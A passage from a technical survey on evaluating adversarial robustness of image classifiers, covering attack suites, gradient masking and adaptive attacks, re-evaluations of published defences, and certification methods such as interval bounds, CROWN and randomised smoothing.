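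The argument for omitting FAB has the same gap. Wang calls it much less effective than the other attacks and no threat to the models in the study. That is plausible for ordinary adversarially trained networks, on which FAB adds little in the 2020 results. On a model with an abrupt switch, FAB might break images that the other attacks miss, or it might fail completely, as it did on the k-winners-take-all model. Running the full suite on a few hundred images for one old model and its modified version would have shown whether the offset was the same for both. The larger gains, such as 5.6 points on one CIFAR-10 model, are much less likely to come from the offset alone.

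### What a suite needs

- A gradient attack with an adjustable step size and a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. It does most of the work on ordinary adversarially trained models, and targeted runs are worth their cost on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, untargeted runs often did better.
- A second gradient attack with a different objective, such as the smallest successful change. It covers some of the first one's failures and also provides the curve over ε.
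- An attack that uses no gradients, with enough queries to make a difference. It is often the weakest on well-behaved models, so an evaluator who chose attacks by their average strength would drop it, and would then have nothing that worked on a discontinuous model.
- A test of convergence. Doubling the steps, restarts and queries on a sample of images, separately for each model, shows whether accuracy is still falling. If it falls for one model and not for its rival, the short test favours the first.
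- A test of the code. Accuracy should reach zero when the attack may change the image without limit, and the attack should return the best image it found.
- Published settings, including the library and its version, the loss, the number of passes and the list of test images. A list of which images each attack broke is better still, since other researchers can then add an attack without repeating the rest.
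- At least one attack built for the defence under test. A fixed suite treats every model alike, and its designers could not anticipate every mechanism that a later defence might use.

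## Fitting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is testing. It is usually needed because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A model with masked gradients does well under PGD but badly under attacks that work around the masking, so a comparison that relies on PGD tends to rank it above models that are more robust.

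### How gradients fail, and the remedies

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence can mask its gradients. One is to include a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attack is still possible, because raising the value from 100 to 108 makes it round to 112, which changes the classifier's input by 16.

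Other defences alter the input at random, for example by shifting it or dropping pixels. The gradient then differs from run to run, so a step that raises the loss under one random draw may lower it under another.

Gradients can also fail when a defence runs an optimisation loop on each input, for example to find a similar image that looks more like the training data. Differentiating through the loop multiplies the gradient by a factor for each round. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

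The standard remedy for a non-differentiable step is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write g for the preprocessing step and f for the classifier behind it. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can simply pretend that g does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

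In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the rounding with its substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker or useless.

Against randomness, the attacker averages. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If t is the defence's random change to the input and t₁ to tₙ are independent draws of it,

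$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker recomputes this average at every step. For optimisation loops, Athalye and colleagues instead search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so they do not need to differentiate through it.

They tried these techniques on nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without proofs. Seven depended on masking, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models the developers had chosen. One of the two defences without masking was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

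### Warning signs

Some results suggest that a white-box attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
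- A larger perturbation budget does not bring more successes.

Any of these means the gradient attack has missed something, though the cause may just be a bad step size or too few steps. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing black-box and white-box attacks image by image and examining the images that only the black-box attack broke. That comparison can mislead on randomised models, because gradient-free attacks also do badly on them. For these models, an evaluator can fix the random draw, check that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually.

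Developers can also misread these signs. One defence combined many small classifiers through an error-correcting code, and its developers published a curve of accuracy against the ℓ∞ budget ε as evidence that it did not mask gradients. The curve still showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn any image grey. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, traced the problem to a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the code. After they removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

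Masking can also appear in a method that nobody designed to mask anything. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the model's predicted probabilities, and β sets how much that counts against clean accuracy. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained models on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies, in percent:

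| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Masked | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The masked run looks four points better under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of ten seeds produced masked models. Raising β to 6 or the batch size to 512 reduced that to none. With β = 1, every run was masked at every setting they tried.

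Many studies use TRADES as a baseline. A team that picks its best TRADES run by PGD accuracy may pick one with masked gradients. The baseline then looks too strong if the team reports PGD accuracy, and too weak if it reports AutoAttack accuracy.

Li and colleagues detect masking during training with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let xᵏ be the image at which the attack stopped and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss there:

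$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta\in S}\ \big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) uses the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could increase within the perturbation budget. It should be near zero if the attack has converged. In runs with gradient masking, it jumps suddenly while PGD accuracy hardly changes. Some of these runs later recovered on their own. For the rest, Li and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. FOSC can miss masking, however, because it is also zero when the gradient has vanished completely.

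### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, most developers of defences knew about BPDA and EOT. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the field's main conferences, and weakened all of them. They write that almost all of the papers included adaptive attacks, although they describe three as having no adaptive analysis, or no explicit one. The result shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own developers is weak evidence that the defence works. It is not an estimate of how often published defences fail in general, because the thirteen were picked to illustrate different ideas.

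The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of six of the defences. The ℓ∞ budget was about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Adapted attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Estimate the slope over a wider region |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | Remove the unstable arithmetic |
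| Diverse ensemble | 48.4 | 0 | Larger and more steps, then a different attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 | Differentiate through the random mixing |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50 | 32 | Average gradients over 40 random draws |
| One detector per class | 55 | 37 | Target each wrong class in turn |

None of these attacks needed a new technique. The diverse ensemble, several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, had been tested against attacks of only ten iterations. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 iterations cut it to 10%. Repeating each attack three times cut it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, repeated a few times, fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

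Mixup inference averages a model's outputs over blends of the input with other images. To attack it adaptively, its developers ran several attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because, on an adversarially trained model, this attack did hardly better than one that ignored the defence. They instead averaged over the random blends at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell almost to the 42.5% that the underlying model had without the defence.

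Sometimes an attack failed because it used an unsuitable loss. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Its developers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 3. Adding 4 to both raises this loss from 3 to 7 but leaves the answer unchanged. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore maximise the loss without fooling the defence. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score of the attacker's target class minus the highest other score, which is above zero exactly when the defence chooses the target class.

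Complicated defences had also led their developers to use complicated attacks. One attack summed four loss terms without balancing them, and the PGD code used against the same defence left out the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues usually found that a defence depended mainly on one or two components, and attacked those. For example, one classifier computed each class's score from four terms, but only one term differed much between classes.

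That classifier also chose random values at test time, and it misclassified some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting one of those images until the classifier made an error. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is about 64%. A study of a randomised model therefore has to state whether an attack must succeed once, on average or nearly always, and apply the same rule to every model.

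Several developers had combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination worked better than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that some combinations did worse than adversarial training alone. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40%. This is probably because adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. If the added defence masks the gradients, the attack finds weak examples, and the model learns to resist only those. A study of a combined defence therefore needs adversarial training alone as a baseline.

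### k-winners-take-all under increasing effort

A k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs the network keeps, so the loss jumps between plateaus. The gradient describes only the current plateau, as the network's developers intended.

In the 2020 re-test, AutoAttack cut the network's accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which lowered it to 7.40%.

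Tramèr and colleagues attacked the developers' adversarially trained ResNet-18, for which the paper had claimed 50.0% accuracy. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the average slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The attack needs about two million evaluations per image, compared with 5,000 queries for Square Attack in AutoAttack. But the threat model had set no limit on computation, so the result still counts against the defence.

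### Can one test rank every defence?

Croce and colleagues wanted RobustBench to rank models with a single suite, AutoAttack, and restricted entry to make that workable. They exclude models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, models that classify with any randomness, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input. These match the three forms of masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking, and said they would lift them if reliable standard tests for these models appeared.

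RobustBench also flags an entry as potentially unreliable when Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. In the 2021 version of the paper, only the k-winners-take-all model carried the flag. That model satisfied all three entry rules, so the rules alone would not have excluded it. The flag depends on Square Attack succeeding, so a defence that stopped both Square Attack and the gradient attacks would get a high score and no warning. Croce and colleagues therefore also accept adaptive attacks from outsiders, and list the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

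Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on some of the other defences, such as those that reject suspicious inputs.

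Diffusion-based purification is a good test of the entry rules because it is random and differentiating through its many steps takes a lot of computing resources. These defences add noise to an image, then remove it with a generative model before classifying the result. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most developers had treated BPDA as the strongest white-box test, since it avoids the purifier's gradients. For DiffPure, a leading example, the developers did run AutoAttack with full gradients, which they computed by an approximate method.

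Later tests used stronger attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss at intermediate steps of the purification and computed gradients one segment at a time, and it beat earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its own attack, run three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images, left 45.83% or 41.21% accuracy, depending on how the purifier removed the noise, compared with more than 90% on clean images. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with an accompanying test framework, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. These results support RobustBench's decision to keep such models out of a ranking based on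 a fixed suite of attacks.

### How far automation has got

Part of the adapting is easy to automate. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that adjusts to each model as it runs. It records which starting directions led to successes in the first round, uses similar ones more often later, and stops attacking images whose loss stays low. On each of 47 CIFAR models it left lower accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes. However, the attack adapts only its search, so it would not adjust for a detector that must be evaded or a broken logarithm that must be removed. The 47 models also did not include the k-winners-take-all network.

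Language models can attempt the remaining work, since they can read a defence's code and write an attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents 75 defences to break. Of these, 24 were exercises from a self-study course, with code written to be easy to analyse, and 51 were researchers' own implementations. An attack succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean inputs. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, though the paper's counts of real defences broken vary between six and nine. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

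Most of the difficulty was in the software. The newer model produced a working forward pass for 31 of the 51 real defences, usable gradients for 22 and a successful iterative attack for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are poor evidence of what current agents can do. They are also poor evidence that attack design is inherently hard to automate, since agents often failed before they reached that stage.

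Talluri automates the diagnosis instead, using FOSC and a fast feature-based score to screen models before running full attacks. Of the configurations the screening flagged, 92% did have masking. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed, and missing them is the more serious error in a comparison. The fast score's ranking also agreed well with AutoAttack's, but a score that agrees with AutoAttack shares its mistakes on models like k-winners-take-all.

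A standard attack suite can rank ordinary deterministic, differentiable models, and it is a useful first test for all others. If a defence uses a new mechanism, a person or a program still has to work out how that mechanism could fail. The no-free-lunch argument of Tramèr and colleagues rules out one fixed attack for all defences, but it leaves open the possibility of a program that designs a new attack for each one.

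### Equal settings and equal effort

Running the same attack on every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues tested a TRADES model and a model trained with adversarial interpolation, both on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same budget. Under PGD with 100 iterations, the TRADES model kept 54.02% accuracy and the interpolation model 66.72%. Under their stronger attack, the figures were 53.01% and 36.21%. Although the PGD settings were identical for both models, PGD overestimated the interpolation model's robustness by far more and so ranked the two in the wrong order.

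Tailoring the attack to only one model also biases the comparison, and the direction of the bias matters. Suppose a new method keeps 56% accuracy under an attack built for it, and its rival keeps 53% under AutoAttack alone. The new method leads despite the extra effort spent attacking it, so attacking the rival equally hard could only widen the gap. If the developers built a special attack for the rival and gave their own method only AutoAttack, the same three-point lead would mean very little. *ADBM* proposed a purifier to compete with DiffPure, which gave its developers a motive to attack DiffPure harder. Its stronger attack makes for a fair comparison only if the new purifier faced an attack tailored to it with equal effort.

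For older defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend citing the accuracy under the strongest known attack, even if the original paper reported a higher one. That is right, but it favours new defences, because many teams have attacked the old ones. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under the two strongest attacks on RobustBench differed by only 0.03 points, so the lower figure is probably close to final. A new defence's figure usually comes from attacks run by its own developers, and Carlini and colleagues counted only about one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed defences.

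Pooling the attacks can reduce the imbalance. Each team runs every attack in the study, including those built for other defences, on every model where it makes sense, and scores each image by the worst result. This takes little extra work once the code exists, but each defence still needs a separate attempt, because an attack designed around one mechanism may be useless against another. The study can allow the same working hours and computation for each attempt, and assign it to people who did not develop the defence.

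The record of that work should let a reader judge whether the effort was equal. For each model, it should list the weaknesses the attackers suspected, the attacks they tried, including those that failed, the settings and how they chose them, and the accuracy after each attempt. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that incomplete adaptive tests persist partly because earlier papers showed only the final, successful attack and didn't explain how it was found. A new attack should also be tested, for example on a defence already known to be broken, because an attack that never works makes every model look robust.

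Others can continue the work only if they have the code and the exact trained model from the paper, preferably with a short script that classifies an image using the complete defence. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. Publishing the adversarial examples also lets anyone check, without rerunning the attack, that each one stays within the budget and fools the model.

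## How certificates are computed

A verifier works with margins: the logit z_y of the correct class minus the logit z_j of each other class. The classifier is right about an altered image x′ when all of these are positive, so the verifier computes a number that the smallest of them cannot fall below:

$$\underline{m}\ \le\ \min_{x'}\ \min_{j\neq y}\ \big(z_y(x')-z_j(x')\big)$$

Here x′ ranges over every change the threat model allows. A positive bound is a certificate. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

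Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so verifiers replace the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the proof is valid only if the larger set includes every activation that a real input produces, though it may also include activations that no real input produces. An incomplete verifier computes one bound from this set and stops, while a complete verifier keeps refining the bound and would reach a definite answer given unlimited time.

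### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in a layer from the bounds of the layer before. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, illustrates IBP with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
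2. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies in [0, 2].
3. Subtracting that from 2 puts y in [0, 2].

These limits are exact, since y is 0 when both inputs are 1. If y were a margin, IBP would correctly give no certificate, because the two classes tie at that point. With 2.5 in place of 2, the lower limit would be 0.5 and IBP would give a certificate.

The limits are exact here because x₁ and x₂ vary independently. They are loose for the margin 1 + h₁ − h₂ when the hidden units h₁ and h₂ both equal the same input x in [−1, 1]. The true margin is always 1 because the units cancel, but IBP stores only the interval [−1, 1] for each unit. It therefore combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and gets a lower limit of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, even though no input produces that combination.

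For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, IBP tracks the centre μ and half-width r of each interval:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network, according to Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They also avoid some looseness by bounding the margin directly instead of each logit. If the two logits are h + 1 and h, with h in [−1, 1], separate bounds allow a margin as low as −1, while subtracting first gives exactly 1.

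Because |W| makes every weight positive, the errors in a layer add up and never cancel. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLU layers narrow them, but only by about half when the intervals are wide. A single layer can make a proof fail. In one of their examples, the highest wrong logit is always at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the interval calculation allows it to be 0.6 above.

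### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which bounds the margin with a linear function of the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. It works backwards from the output, rewriting each layer's units in terms of the layer before. For the margin 1 + h₁ − h₂, it replaces both units with x, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

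ReLUs complicate this because they are not linear. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, there are three cases. When l is at least 0, the unit simply passes z on, and when u is at most 0, it outputs zero. When the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

$$a\,z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

Any slope a in that range gives a valid lower line. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

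Suppose h₁ and h₂ in the previous example are both ReLU(x). The true margin is still 1. Intervals put each unit in [0, 1], so the lower limit is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, just short of a certificate. CROWN uses the lower line for h₁, which raises the margin, and the upper line for h₂, which reduces it:

$$1 + a\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \big(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)x$$

With a = 1, the smallest value over [−1, 1] is also 0. With a = ½, x cancels and the bound is 0.5, which is a certificate. Later versions of CROWN therefore search for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope tried gives a valid bound, so the search cannot invalidate the proof.

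Once the bound is a linear function of the image, its minimum has a simple formula. An ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower a function with coefficients w by at most ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For coefficients 2 and −3 and a budget of 0.1, the margin can fall by up to 0.5. For an ℓ2 budget, the formula uses the length of w instead of that sum, so the same method covers both norms. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Because the lines depend on ε, they repeated the calculation in a binary search to find the largest budget they could certify for an image.

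### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers remove the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. They pick an unstable ReLU and compute separate bounds for positive and negative inputs to it. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes both units equal to x in one case and to zero in the other, and the bound is exactly 1 in both. If a case still has a negative bound, the verifier splits it again at another unit. Meanwhile, an attack looks for a counterexample, which would end the search.

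In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unstable unit, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion cases, and the speed of each bound matters a great deal. Linear programming can take full account of the conditions that define a case but is slow, while the original CROWN is fast but cannot use those conditions. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added an adjustable multiplier for each split, which brings the condition into the fast calculation. The resulting verifier was up to three orders of magnitude faster than those based on linear programming. If the verifier stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid.

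A complete search can also find errors that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two.

Verification of each image ends with a proof of robustness, a counterexample or a time-out. Certified accuracy counts a time-out as a failure. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, then tried a relaxation that needs less computation, and counted the image as attackable if both were inconclusive. This keeps certified accuracy a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, but it also makes the score depend on the time limit and the hardware.

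A certified accuracy near zero can result entirely from time-outs. Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their adversarially trained networks as approximately zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Stopping early was reasonable, since at that limit a full test set of 10,000 images could take 116 days on one machine. But even if the ten images were a random sample, the true certified accuracy could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The result is even weaker evidence of how many images an attacker could break.

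### Training a network to be easy to verify

Certified training makes the bound part of the training loss. In the IBP version of Gowal and colleagues, the intervals give a set of worst-case logits ẑ, which combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limit for every other class. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and κ is the weight on the clean image. If the correct class has a logit of 4, in the interval [2, 6], and the only other class has a logit of 1, in [−1, 3], the worst-case logits are 2 and 3. The clean loss is about 0.05 and the worst-case loss about 1.31. With κ = ½ the total is 0.68, so the network gets a strong push to change even though it classifies the clean image correctly and may be robust on it.

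Training on this loss from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with κ = 1 and a budget of zero, then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise the budget to its target. The network learns weights that keep its intervals narrow, so a bound that is very loose for an ordinary network becomes fairly tight for this one. But clean accuracy is lower, because the network must react less to its input to keep the intervals narrow. Müller and colleagues call this over-regularisation.

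Their own method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), reduces that pressure by computing intervals for only a small part of the allowed region. An attack first finds a damaging image x*. The method then places a box of half-width τ = λε near it, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the centre just far enough for the whole box to stay within the budget:

$$x_c = P_{\varepsilon-\tau}(x^*),\qquad L_{\mathrm{SABR}} = \ell\big(\hat z(x_c,\tau),\,y\big)$$

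Here P projects onto the changes of size at most ε − τ, and ẑ(x_c, τ) are the worst-case logits for the small box. Suppose a colour value is 100, the budget is 8 levels and λ is 0.25, so τ is 2. If the attack raises the value to 108, the projection moves the centre to 106, and the interval covers 104 to 108 instead of the full 92 to 108. Müller and colleagues proved that, under a condition they saw in trained networks, an interval's width after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with its width before the layer. Shrinking the input box to a quarter of its width therefore shrinks the output box, on average, to less than a quarter of its width.

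MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, doesn't need a small box. It adds the loss at an attacked image x_adv to the interval loss over the full region, with a weight α:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(z(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big) + \alpha\,\ell(\hat z,y)$$

If the attack loss is 0.4, the interval loss 3.0 and α is 0.1, the total is 0.66. Both methods can be adjusted between adversarial training (λ or α near 0) and full interval training (λ or α equal to 1). De Palma and colleagues found that the best α depends on the verifier used after training, and that less precise verifiers need a larger α.

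Neither loss is a certificate, because the worst allowed image may lie outside SABR's box, and a weighted average that includes an attack loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The results are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the full region.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

For a fixed network, a tighter bound certifies at least as many images as a looser one. But training with a looser bound often produces a network on which more images can be certified. Kaulen and colleagues confirm that the best current certified training methods still use interval bounds, which are among the loosest available.

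*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two other properties of a bound, its continuity (whether it changes without jumps when the weights change slightly) and its sensitivity (how strongly it reacts to such changes). CROWN's slope rule can cause a jump. For a unit with l = −1 and u = 0.99, the rule sets a = 0, so the lower line at z = −1 is 0. If a tiny weight change raises u to 1.01, the rule sets a = 1, and the line at the same point drops to −1. Such jumps break gradient descent's assumption that small steps have small effects. The end points of an interval, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

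Gowal and colleagues also suggest a more practical reason. Intervals take so little compute that the team could train larger networks and try many more settings. Some of interval training's advantage in early comparisons may therefore have come from extra tuning rather than the bound itself.

Training with a closer estimate of the true worst-case loss doesn't always produce a better network. De Palma and colleagues measured how closely SABR, MTL-IBP and a related loss approximated the worst-case loss at different settings. The settings with the closest approximation did not always give the best balance of clean and certified accuracy.

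### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far have to analyse the network layer by layer, which becomes too expensive for very large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by certifying a different classifier. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer:

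$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian and independent for every colour value, with standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, the answer of g cannot change under any ℓ2 change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the value that a standard normal variable falls below 99% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

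The proof bounds how quickly an attacker could reduce the winning share. Moving the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that give the winner a share p at the original image, the one whose share falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. With that classifier, the winner's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 could reduce the share from 99% to 91%, and reducing it to half would take a move of at least 1.16. No method could certify a larger ℓ2 radius from p and σ alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary fails beyond that distance.

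The formula assumes the worst about the losing votes by giving them all to one rival. A fuller version uses the runner-up's share q:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this version can certify an image even when p is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the radius is about 0.15, while the simpler formula gives no certificate.

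Computing the certificate requires no knowledge of how f works, so f can be a network of any size. But f must classify very noisy pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 size of about 28, 24 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Their ImageNet classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that raising σ increases the average certified radius only up to a point, after which the radius falls because the regions that g assigns to some classes shrink.

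### Samples, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and a fresh set of 100,000 to count how often the network predicts that class. They use this count to compute a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true value of p with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula for R. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the image counts as not certified.

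The number of samples affects the result even when the vote shares stay the same. With σ = 0.5, 990 votes out of 1,000 certify a radius of about 0.99, while 99,000 out of 100,000 certify a little under 1.15. There is also a hard limit. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), so no image can get a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 the limits are:

| Samples | Largest radius, in units of σ | With σ = 0.5 |
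|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 2.17 |

Starting from 100,000 samples, each tenfold increase raises the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ. This limit also explains why plots of certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers suddenly drop to zero. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, every model has zero certified accuracy at a radius of 1, however robust it is.

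Ordinary predictions also need sampling, but Cohen and colleagues use far fewer noisy copies for them and abstain if the vote counts of the top two classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate without breaking the certificate, because a change just inside the certified radius can leave the correct class with only slightly more than half the votes. The classifier then abstains most of the time.

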